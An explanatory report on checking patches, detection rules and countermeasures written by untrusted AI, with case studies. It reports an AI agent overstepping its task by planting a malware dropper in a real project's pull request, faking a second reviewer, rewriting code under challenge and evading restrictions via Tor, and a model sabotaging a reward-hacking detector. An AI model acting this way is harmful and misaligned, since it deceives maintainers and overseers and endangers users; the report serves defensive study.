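# Validating patches, detection rules and countermeasures made by an untrusted AI

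## What has to be checked, and what distrust of the maker means

Computer security and public health both rely on *defensive artifacts*, which are things made to prevent or detect harm, such as software fixes, attack detection rules, vaccines and diagnostic tests. People used to make nearly all of them, but AI systems now write software fixes by the thousand and help write detection rules and design medical products. The people who depend on these artifacts often have no independent grounds for trusting the AI that made them. They need a way to confirm that an artifact works and does no hidden harm without relying on the maker's word.

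A *patch* is a change to a program's code meant to remove a flaw. Programmers write *source code*, which is text that people can read. A compiler translates it into a *compiled program*, the machine instructions that the computer runs and that almost nobody reads. A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the outcome with the expected one. Much of the world's shared software is open source, which means that anyone may read and copy its source code, but a *maintainer* decides which changes enter a project. An outsider submits a patch as a *pull request*, a proposed code change that the maintainer either merges into the project or turns down. Users get the change in the project's next release, often as a compiled program.

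A *detection rule* is a pattern or classifier that flags harmful files, network traffic, behaviour or orders. Antivirus software relies on such rules, and so do the systems DNA manufacturers use to screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences. In biosecurity, a *countermeasure* is a vaccine, drug, diagnostic test or screening tool used against a biological threat.

### Three reasons for distrust

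The simplest reason to distrust an AI is that it makes mistakes. It may misread the code, treat a symptom as the cause, or report a flaw that does not exist. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, analysed 34 AI-generated vulnerability reports in November 2026 and found that 19 described no vulnerability. AI-generated patches often fail too. Bressers (2026) titled a podcast with one study's co-author *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*.

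A third party may also have manipulated the AI. An attacker can poison the training data by planting material where the developer will collect it, so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. An attacker can also hide instructions in the input. An AI that repairs a program reads source files, comments and bug reports, many of them written by strangers, and models do not reliably separate the material they are working on from the instructions they should follow. Either can happen even if the developer is honest and the model behaves well in every other job.

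The AI may instead act against the defender, because its operator wants it to or because training has left it with aims that the defender does not share. A defender can plan for this without thinking it likely. People have acted against defenders before. Chiang (2026) points out in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* that the malicious releases of xz, a common compression tool, came from a developer account that was already trusted.

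All of these call for checking the work, but they should be kept apart because the same check can be ample for one and nearly worthless for another. Suppose a defender tests a patched program on 500 random inputs. If a careless patch mishandles one input in a hundred, the chance that all 500 tests miss the mistake is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent, and more tests would lower it further. Now suppose that the maker means harm, and that the program misbehaves only when one eight-byte field holds one particular value. The field has 2 to the power of 64 possible values, so a million random tests would have roughly one chance in 18 trillion of including the one that triggers the misbehaviour.

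The testing is just as thorough in the second case, but a deliberate maker puts flaws where the checker does not look, while honest mistakes occur regardless of where the checker looks. In an open-source project the maker can usually read the tests too. A *held-out test*, which the maker has not seen and cannot tailor its work to, removes that advantage, but it does not make a flaw that rarely shows up any easier to find.

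When someone has manipulated the AI through poisoned training data or planted instructions, random testing does as badly as it does against a hostile AI, because the harm was chosen deliberately. But the manipulated model isn't pursuing a hidden plan of its own, and a different model, trained on different data, may well detect what the first one did. A second copy of the same model is a much poorer checker because it was trained on the same poisoned data and, if it reads the same files, will be exposed to the same planted instructions.

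So "it passed 500 tests" has no fixed value as evidence. Its value depends on what the defender suspects.

### Four questions

Whatever the reason for distrust, a check on a defensive artifact has to answer four questions:

1. Does the artifact stop the stated harm?
2. Does it leave the rest working?
3. Does it add anything harmful?
4. Is the thing deployed the thing examined?

To determine whether the harm has stopped, or whether the rest still works, a reviewer needs some idea of what the artifact is supposed to do. A *specification* states exactly what it must and must not do. Most software has only a partial specification, scattered over documentation, tests and the maintainer's memory, so engineers distinguish a *plausible patch*, which passes the checks it was given, from a *correct patch*, which removes the cause of the flaw and leaves intended behaviour unchanged.

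The question about added harm is different because a test needs an expected result, and nobody has a list of the harms a maker might have thought of. The extreme case is a *backdoor*, a deliberately hidden way to make a system misbehave, known to whoever planted it. A program with a backdoor can meet its full specification for years.

The last question is whether the object in use matches the one that was examined. Software passes through compilers, build servers and download sites before it is used. A vaccine has to be made in a factory, which is why regulators are concerned with each batch as well as the design.

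All four also apply to detection rules, but a hostile maker would usually sabotage a rule by leaving something out. This creates a *hidden gap*, a class of harmful cases that the rule silently lets through, and leaves nothing foreign in the rule for a reviewer to find. Checking whether the rule stops the harm is then almost the same as checking whether its maker sabotaged it, and a good score on known attacks isn't enough to establish either.

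### One flaw, five patches

An invented example shows how the questions differ. A program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name, where one byte holds one plain English letter, and copies the name in without checking its length. A name of 200 bytes runs 136 bytes past the end and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it. The program may crash, or an attacker who chooses the extra bytes well may take control of it. Real programs contain the same mistake. A public dashboard of AI-found flaws kept by Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, lists an unchecked copy into a 32-byte space in OpenSC, a software package for smart cards.

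A researcher reports the flaw and attaches a *proof of concept*, an input that triggers it, in this case a name made of 200 letter As. According to the project's documentation, the software should accept any name of up to 64 bytes and refuse longer ones with an error message. The project then receives five patches for the flaw.

Patch A measures the name before copying it and rejects anything over 64 bytes. Patch B rejects only the name made of 200 As, so a name of 201 As still overruns the space. Patch C rejects every name over 30 bytes, which fixes the overflow but also locks out a user whose name has twelve Tamil characters, because each character takes three bytes in UTF-8, for a total of 36. Patch D contains the same length check as patch A and, in a different file, an unrelated change that loosens the rule on who may log in as an administrator. Patch E has the same source code as patch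 A, but the program that users download was built from different code.

| Patch | Stops the overflow? | Leaves the rest working? | Free of added harm? | Shipped program is the one examined? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct fix | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: blocks only the reported input | **No** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C: rejects legitimate names | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| D: correct fix with an unrelated change | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
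| E: correct source, other program shipped | In the source, yes | In the source, yes | In the source, yes | **No** |

The obvious check is to apply the patch, compile the program and run the proof of concept again. All five patches pass it. A test with names of many lengths exposes B and C, but not D, because D's length check is sound and the rightful administrators can still log in. To catch D, somebody has to read the whole change, or at least ask why a fix for names touches the login code. Even if the extra change had only tidied a comment, the maintainer would have had to read it to know it was harmless. Reading cannot expose E, because there is nothing wrong with what the reader sees. The first three answers for E are true of that version of the program, but the version people run is different.

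It would be unsafe to sort the patches by motive, with B and C as blunders and D and E as sabotage, because the defender cannot tell from a patch what its maker intended. An AI told to make a failing test pass may produce B innocently, and a hostile one may produce B because it leaves the flaw open while being labelled "fixed". D and E can also be accidents, since an over-eager assistant might loosen a login rule while cleaning up, and a neglected build server might ship old code. The defender can still decide which intentions the check has to withstand.

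### Why defences need more care than other software

A bad defence can be worse than none, partly because defences often have privileged access. Antivirus software has to open every file on a machine, including files made by attackers, so it commonly runs with rights that ordinary programs lack. Anthropic's dashboard includes high-severity flaws in the code that ClamAV, an antivirus engine, uses to unpack suspicious files, and in Suricata, which inspects network traffic for intrusions. Nothing suggests that anyone planted these flaws, but someone who did plant one would gain the same access as the software. Vaccines are in a comparable position because health services give them to large numbers of healthy people.

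Defenders are also under pressure to patch quickly, because attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw in every machine that still runs the old version. AI has increased this pressure. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, urged network defenders to shorten the time they spend testing and deploying patches. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company will allow 30 days rather than 90 before it makes a serious flaw public, on the grounds that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but the change leaves maintainers a third of the time to write a fix or examine someone else's. Anthropic says it will supply a patch or other mitigation with its reports where possible, so maintainers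 will have less to write but more to check.

Code labelled as a security update can also get less scrutiny. Many organisations install such updates automatically, and a reviewer who would query an odd line in a new feature may let it through in a fix for a critical flaw, because the harm from delay is easier to see than the harm from a hidden defect. This makes patches an attractive way to get harmful code onto many machines.

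### The scale of AI patching

The 2026 figures are easy to misread because programmes count candidate flaws, confirmed flaws, reports and patches, and press coverage mixes up these counts. AI did not write all of the patches counted.

Through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, so that they can find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. According to Anthropic's dashboard, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws in open-source software as of 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects, including 3,225 without outside review. Maintainers had patched 629. Anthropic's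 *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as patches that landed after the report went out, regardless of who or what wrote them. Users may not have installed them yet.

Even the count of 629 fixes is disputed. Poireault reported that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's separate ledger of individual findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) notes that candidates and ledger entries describe different stages of the process. That explains why the totals differ, but it doesn't obviously explain why one record shows almost three times as many fixes as the other. The security writer Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic withheld the details in the earlier progress report and in effect asked for trust.

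Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and can propose fixes, is a better guide to how much patching AI itself does. In its first three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this was fast largely because companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteer maintainers.

OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak, an effort to help defenders use its models to find and repair software flaws. Its Patch the Planet program serves open-source projects, and the security firm Trail of Bits does much of the work. At the launch in June, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) described 19 projects, hundreds of security issues and dozens of merged patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 37 merged patches, including new tests and features as well as fixes. The firm's later, undated tally lists 2,036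 potential bugs reported, 1,357 of them confirmed, and 466 fixes merged, with 70 codebases under review. Trail of Bits engineers examine every security finding by hand before a maintainer sees it, and maintainers decide which patches to deploy. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reported that Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies led by the software firm Chainguard, had developed more than 2,000 patches across 500 open-source projects by June.

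The smallest programme gives the most information about how much work checking takes. MDASH is Microsoft's "multi-model agentic scanning harness", in which several AI models search code for flaws. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot with the code-hosting site GitHub in which MDASH produced thousands of raw findings, which people reduced to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Seven Microsoft researchers confirmed the problems by hand and drafted the fixes, spending about two days on each project. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had been released, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026). A maintainer of ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to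 an hour.

This kind of checking does not scale to tens of thousands of findings. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported a backlog of more than 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, and named human validation as the bottleneck. The new service, OSS Scanner, avoids this bottleneck by sending enrolled projects reports with proposed fixes straight from the models, as Gooding (2026) describes in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. The maintainer is then the first person to look at the report or the fix.

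## Cases in which a fix or a trusted component hid harm

In July 2026 an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself over many steps) sent an unrequested bug fix to the maintainer of myNetwork, an open-source project on GitHub. The fix worked, but the pull request also contained malicious code. The agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

Few such cases are public. Four are documented well enough to trace what the fix or component was for, what it hid, which checks it passed and how someone discovered the harm.

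### The Mythos 5 pull request

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models for dangerous abilities, ran a capture-the-flag exercise in which an agent must break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet, and staff catalogued 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

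One agent took most of the 19 actions in a single long effort. After failing to reach the data by permitted means, it noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that the agent then searched for a repository from which that machine might be downloading software, so that it could plant something there. It chose myNetwork, partly because the developer's email address used a domain the agent had already seen in the test network's records, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The project actually had no connection with the test.

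The agent offered the pull request as an ordinary contribution, but it contained a dropper, a small program that installs other malware. Anyone who tested only the bug fix would have approved the pull request.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the code and warned the maintainer. The agent then altered the code to look harmless and said the suspicious part was left over from private testing. It kept pressing for a merge, and used a second account to pose as a myNetwork user who had independently reviewed the change and found it useful. Demir told Reuters that the replies from two apparently separate people made him doubt his conclusion. He settled the question by running the code in an isolated environment and analysing it with Claude's help. The maintainer closed the request on security grounds.

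The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent's effort lasted 34 hours. Deutscher's *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers, who wrote that the run ended when the agent used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to read and write. The agent was still lobbying for approval when the run ended.

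The agent supplied its own second opinion with almost no effort, so a friendly comment from an unknown account is a very weak check. It also rewrote the project history of its contribution once someone had challenged it. A reviewer who arrived late would have seen a cleaner change than the one Demir saw. An approval is therefore meaningful only if it refers to one exact version of the code.

On 28 July, general network monitoring alerted AISI's security team to data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network that the agent had used to get past GitHub's restrictions. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents' actions in real time. It found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several instances harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

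The conditions were unusual, and AISI asks readers to interpret the incident with caution. Staff had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking and had opened the agents' access to the internet. Some runs used the instructions for a different version of the challenge, which wrongly ruled out the intended solution and left the agent with a nearly impossible task. This mistake only partly explains the incident, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. The prompts also did not tell the agents to leave real people alone. AISI could not establish whether or when the agent understood that its targets were real.

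The agent was assigned to retrieve the protected data, and it wrote the bug fix, which nobody had asked for, to get code onto a machine. The incident is therefore weak evidence about what Mythos 5 does when a maintainer asks it to repair a flaw, though it is better evidence about what an open-source project may receive from strangers.

### What the October assessments added

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine Mythos 5 runs that affected outsiders. Constantin reports that the company called the episode a serious failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not keep to its developer's intentions.

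Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether the agent had made an honest mistake. During the incident it had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. Because a long task produces more text than a model can hold at once, the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

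With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it kept attacking. With 16 additions it attacked in every sample, but in only 3 of 25 when the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". All of the other six models except Claude Opus 5.5 showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions.

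The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often bad. It found a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the repository and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although a human programmer who uses such an assistant would keep the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of those they observed led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would let the model continue the task. They call this motivated reasoning. Anthropic's researchers proposed a related cause, "momentum", in which the model takes its notes and earlier actions as signs that someone has already approved what it is doing. Both explanations could be true, and neither team had the evidence to confirm either.

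An agent's running commentary on its own work can mislead a defender who relies on it. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate Anthropic incident in which the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct, because the model's faulty reasoning would have justified it. Questioning the model separately worked better, at least when it had the evidence in front of it. Demir likewise got useful help from Claude against code that another Claude model had written. But accurate answers don't make a model more trustworthy to write code if it then acts against them, so the questions have to cover the code as well as the model's intentions.

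The AISI team then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how widespread the behaviour was. The table gives the share of samples in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
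| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models do much better, including in the company's own replays of the incident. But they are also much better at recognising alignment tests, and the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement depended on the models knowing they were being observed. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that in 89 per cent of samples it stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, so it may have believed it was harming nobody. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September that the model did this more often than its predecessors.

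When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open an account, while Opus 5 mostly cited the limits of its task or the harm it would do. A low rate that depends on such obstacles could rise as models get better at overcoming them.

### A detector that its author weakened

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that comes closer to the usual situation, in which an AI builds a defensive tool at a defender's request.

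Developers train coding models partly by having them write programs, grading the programs with automatic tests, and reinforcing whatever scores well. A model is *reward hacking* when it gets a good grade without doing the task, for example by writing code that makes the tests report success. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat this way.

Researchers started with a model that had been trained on general text but not yet as an assistant. They taught it about ways to cheat, either by training it on documents that described them or by describing them in the prompt. Then they trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training, choosing tasks on which they knew cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat. When the researchers tested it in other situations, it also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users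 and pretended to be better behaved than it was, although no one had trained it to do these things.

In one test, the model worked as a coding assistant on the research project's own code. The researchers asked it to help build a classifier to detect reward hacking, including the model's own. In 12 per cent of cases, it tried to weaken the work so that cheating would be harder to detect.

The resulting classifier would have flagged some cheating and let other cases through. The researchers caught the sabotage because they had set up the situation to look for it and could read what the model wrote as it worked. A user who only ran the classifier on a few obvious examples would have had much less evidence of the sabotage.

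Talking to the model first would not have helped much. After the researchers gave it standard safety training on chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, such as writing and running code. A short record of good work is not very informative either. If a model has an independent 12 per cent chance of sabotaging each job, the chance that five jobs in a row are clean is about 53 per cent (0.88^5).

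The 12 per cent figure comes from a model that researchers had deliberately led to cheat, so it is not a rate for the assistants that people use. Anthropic said that its ordinary safety evaluations would easily have detected this model's bad behaviour. One of the remedies the team found was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the cheating no longer led to sabotage and deceit.

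Tests of released and nearly released models have been more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues used four frontier models as coding assistants inside a mock AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did often refuse to take part in the research. Refusal is inconvenient but less harmful than sabotage, because the defender knows the tool is missing and does not end up relying on a bad one. The result covers only those four models, all older than Mythos 5, and may not hold for newer ones.

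### Two years of good work on xz

Human attackers can be more patient than either of these models was. Most versions of Linux include a set of compression tools called XZ Utils, which Lasse Collin maintained for years, more or less alone and without pay. In October 2021 an account under the name Jia Tan submitted a first small patch, and many useful contributions followed.

The engineer Russ Cox later reconstructed this history from public mailing lists and code records. In 2022, several accounts with little or no other activity complained that Collin was slow to accept patches and urged him to hand the project to someone with more time. Collin replied that his capacity was limited and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Jia Tan, by then the obvious helper, gained the right to approve changes and published a release for the first time in March 2023. Nobody has publicly identified who was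 behind the Jia Tan account. The complaining accounts were probably part of the same operation, and they served the same purpose as the second account that argued with Demir.

On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 of the xz compression library, presented as a routine update. It compressed and decompressed files correctly, but it also contained a backdoor. On certain Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads the library indirectly, and the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on those machines without logging in.

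The attacker had split the backdoor between two places. The harmful part sat in the public repository, disguised as sample files for testing the compression tools. Such files are supposed to look like gibberish, so few people would try to read them. The instructions that unpacked it and built it into the library were only in the *release archive*, the bundle of files that a project publishes with each version and from which many Linux distributors build their packages. Release archives often contain extra, automatically generated build files, so a difference between the archive and the repository did not look odd. A reviewer who read every line of ordinary source code in the repository would have missed the part that switched the backdoor on.

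The release passed the project's tests, and several distributions accepted it into their development or testing versions. Some developers noticed errors when they ran the new library under Valgrind, a tool that checks for memory bugs. Jia Tan attributed the errors to something harmless and supplied changes that supposedly fixed them. Version 5.6.1, published on 9 March, was the update people installed to fix the problem, but it still contained the backdoor and hid its symptoms better.

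Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident while measuring database performance. He wanted little else running on the machine, but remote logins were using a surprising amount of processor time and taking about half a second longer than before. He also remembered an odd Valgrind warning from some weeks earlier. He traced the delay to the xz library, compared what he found with the public source, and announced the backdoor on a security mailing list on 29 March, less than five weeks after the first bad release. It had not yet reached the stable versions of the major distributions, which run on far more machines than the versions that included it.

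Freund stressed how many coincidences the discovery had needed. A slightly more efficient backdoor might have caused no delay worth investigating. Public code let Freund confirm his suspicion quickly, and the case is often described as a success for open source, but the maintainer's judgement, the tests and the distributors' acceptance had all failed to catch the bad release. Trust in the contributor was the weakest check, because the attacker had spent more than two years earning it in order to get the backdoor accepted.

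### Dual_EC_DRBG and its unexplained constants

The xz backdoor was foreign code that a reviewer could find. The suspicious part of Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator, was instead printed in a public standard, and experts argued over it for years.

Software makes encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys and read the messages. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Dual_EC_DRBG in 2006 as one of four approved random number generators. Its designer was the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's communications and intercepts those of others.

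The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a whole number gives another point on the curve. This multiplication is fast, but at the sizes used, no known method is practical for recovering the number from the original point and the result on ordinary computers. The generator keeps a secret number s, called its state. To produce a random number, it multiplies Q by s and outputs most of one coordinate of the result. It then multiplies P by s and uses a coordinate of that result as its next state.

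An outsider who sees the point sQ cannot work out s, and so cannot predict what comes next. Suppose, however, that whoever chose the constants had picked a secret number d and set P = dQ. That person can multiply the observed point by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the generator's next state, and with it every later output. The standard cuts 16 bits from each output, so the eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time.

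In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this possibility in a short talk at a cryptography conference. They showed that the attack worked with constants they had chosen themselves. They did not accuse NIST or the NSA of keeping such a number, and said they could not know. The standard contained no explanation of where P and Q came from. The designers could have removed the doubt by deriving the points through a public procedure that leaves no room for a secret, such as scrambling a published phrase in a fixed way. The standard let users generate their own points, but products that needed federal certification had to use the official ones.

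Testing the generator's output would not have revealed whether somebody knew d, because the output looks much the same either way. The slight statistical bias that researchers found in 2006 was a separate defect. Certification was a weak check even on ordinary faults. In December 2013 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed that their implementation of Dual_EC_DRBG had a bug that made it unusable. The certified version had passed the required tests, and apparently no user had noticed the bug.

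The 2007 warning made many cryptographers avoid the generator, but the generator stayed in the standard. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, drawing on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, reported that internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator. It dropped Dual_EC_DRBG from a draft revision in April 2014, nearly seven years after the warning, and published the final revision without it in 2015. Reuters meanwhile reported that the security company RSA had accepted 10 million dollars to make the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

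No one has published the number d, so the backdoor is still an inference, though a strong one. A defender did not need to prove it, because the security standard contained an unexplained constant that would have been easy to explain, and that was reason enough to use one of the other three generators.

Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own value of Q. In 2015 the company found unauthorised code in its products, and Stephen Checkoway and colleagues showed that someone had replaced that value in 2012. Anyone who knew the secret behind the new value could decrypt traffic sent over the firewalls' encrypted connections. A design that allows for a hidden key is dangerous even to people who trust its designer, since an intruder may be able to substitute their own key.

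### Makers that somebody else has manipulated

The evidence that a third party can trick an AI into writing a bad patch comes from laboratory experiments, not from any of these four cases. Piotr Przymus, Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito reported in 2025 that misleading bug reports could steer AI repair systems to make the insecure changes an attacker wanted. Yibo Peng and colleagues showed in *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* that coding agents can be led to write patches that pass all the functional tests but still contain a vulnerability.

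### The cases against the four questions

| Case | Stops the stated harm, or does its job? | Leaves the rest working? | Free of added harm? | Deployed thing is the one examined? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 pull request, 2026 | Yes | No fault reported | **No** | Never deployed, but the agent changed the code during review | An outsider read the code and ran it in isolation |
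| Weakened reward-hacking detector, 2025 | **Only in part** | Not at issue | **No**, though the harm lay in what it missed | Yes | Researchers were looking for sabotage |
| xz Utils 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, 2024 | Yes | Almost: logins slowed down | **No** | **No**: the archive differed from the public source | An engineer investigated a half-second delay |
| Dual_EC_DRBG, 2006 to 2014 | **No**, if someone knows d | Yes | **Very probably not** | Usually, but not at Juniper | Mathematical analysis, then leaked documents |

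Tests of normal behaviour did not expose the harm in any of the four cases. In three of them, people who were not responsible for approving the artifact raised the alarm.

These cases cannot show how often a fix or a trusted component hides harm, because they include only the cases that somebody found. The same is true of other famous cases, such as the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders tampered with a company's software while its servers were building it, and the University of Minnesota study, in which researchers deliberately sent flawed patches to the Linux kernel. A backdoor that stays secret is never recorded, so the known cases probably overrepresent clumsy or unlucky attempts.

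Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 per cent of its AISI runs, but those runs were repeated attempts at one exercise under permissive conditions. They were also not independent, because one agent left instructions on GitHub for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. The 60 and 12 per cent figures come from settings that researchers built to bring out bad behaviour.

The largest search so far suggests that severe incidents are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own testing and training, for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found four incidents in which models had broken into real outside systems, all already known to Anthropic, and nothing else as severe. An earlier, narrower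 search had missed one of the four. This kind of search would probably also miss a patch with a subtle flaw or a detection rule with a gap, since neither requires the model to use the internet.

Directly estimating how often AI-written patches hide harm would require a random sample of patches from ordinary use and reviewers who could find it. Even if perfect reviewers examined 1,000 patches and found no hidden harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. If each of the 37,966 candidate flaws on Anthropic's dashboard received one patch, that rate would mean more than a hundred harmful patches.

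## Whether a patch removes the flaw

AI-written patches often fail to remove the flaw, though hidden harm in them may be rare. In three studies published between August and October 2026, AI agents usually stopped the crash or attack that researchers had shown them, but only about a quarter to three-fifths of their patches were full repairs, depending on the model and the flaws.

Most of that gap is the difference between a plausible patch and a correct one. A patch is plausible if it passes a particular set of tests, so it can stop being plausible when somebody adds a test. Correctness depends on what the software is meant to do, which no finite set of tests covers completely. A correct patch can also differ from the one the project's developers wrote. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches that reviewers had judged correct.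 The text of 45 differed from the developers' version, and some changed a different part of the program.

### What each test can settle

Meta's *AutoPatchBench* (2025), an early benchmark for AI repair, divides fixing a crash into four steps: reading the crash report and the code, finding the root cause, changing the code, and verifying the result. Google's first published attempt with language models, which Meta cites, fixed 15 per cent of its cases. A defender who receives a patch from an untrusted AI can repeat only the verification step, for which several tests are available.

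*Fuzzing* feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. Testers usually combine it with a *sanitizer*, a tool that halts the program when it misuses memory and lists the functions that were running at the time.

| Test | Question | How a bad patch can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the program | Does the changed code still compile? | Most wrong changes compile |
| Replaying the proof of concept | Does the known bad input still do harm? | It blocks only that input |
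| Running the project's existing tests | Do the behaviours they cover still work? | The tests never reach the changed code |
| Running the test that developers wrote for their own fix | Does the program behave as intended close to the flaw? | The fault lies outside the few examples in the test |
| Fuzzing | Do any of the generated inputs cause a crash? | The program gives wrong answers without crashing |
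| Comparing behaviour before and after | Does the program still treat harmless inputs as it did? | The chosen inputs miss the affected behaviour |

A test that developers add for a flaw can catch a bad patch that existing tests miss, as happened with a flaw in the programming language PHP. PHP's `range()` function makes a list of the values between two endpoints. If one endpoint was a decimal number and the other an empty array, PHP wrongly handled both as text and crashed. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares two fixes. The developers corrected the line that decides how to handle the endpoints. A more defensive patch raises an error just before the crash would occur if either endpoint is not text. Both stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive patch also rejects a number paired with a numeral written as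 text, such as 9.9 and '0', which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers had added a test for this case.

Such a test exists only once the developers have fixed the flaw themselves, so it helps researchers who study old flaws more than a maintainer with a new one. But a maintainer always has the vulnerable program, which *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) uses as its baseline. A patch should change the program's behavior on the harmful input but not on harmless ones.

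The main example comes from OpenSC, the smart-card software. The program converted a name into a number and used the number as a position in a table, without checking that the table was long enough. One candidate patch added a faulty length check and also reversed the test for whether the name was valid, so the program refused every valid name. The patch compiled and passed the developers' tests, and it stopped the crash because the program never reached the table. Running both versions on a single ordinary name exposes the error, since the old version creates a file and the new one refuses.

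Sarker and Lahiri tried this on 134 developer patches and 251 patches known to alter the program's behaviour. It raised detection of the behaviour-changing patches from 6 per cent to 64 per cent. A version in which an AI looked for differences without running the programs detected 79 per cent, but it can report differences that do not exist. Comparison also flags deliberate changes. In another OpenSC fix, for example, the developers made the program stop and return an error where it had previously carried on. The maintainer therefore has a specific difference to examine, but still has to decide whether it is a fault.

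### PatchBench

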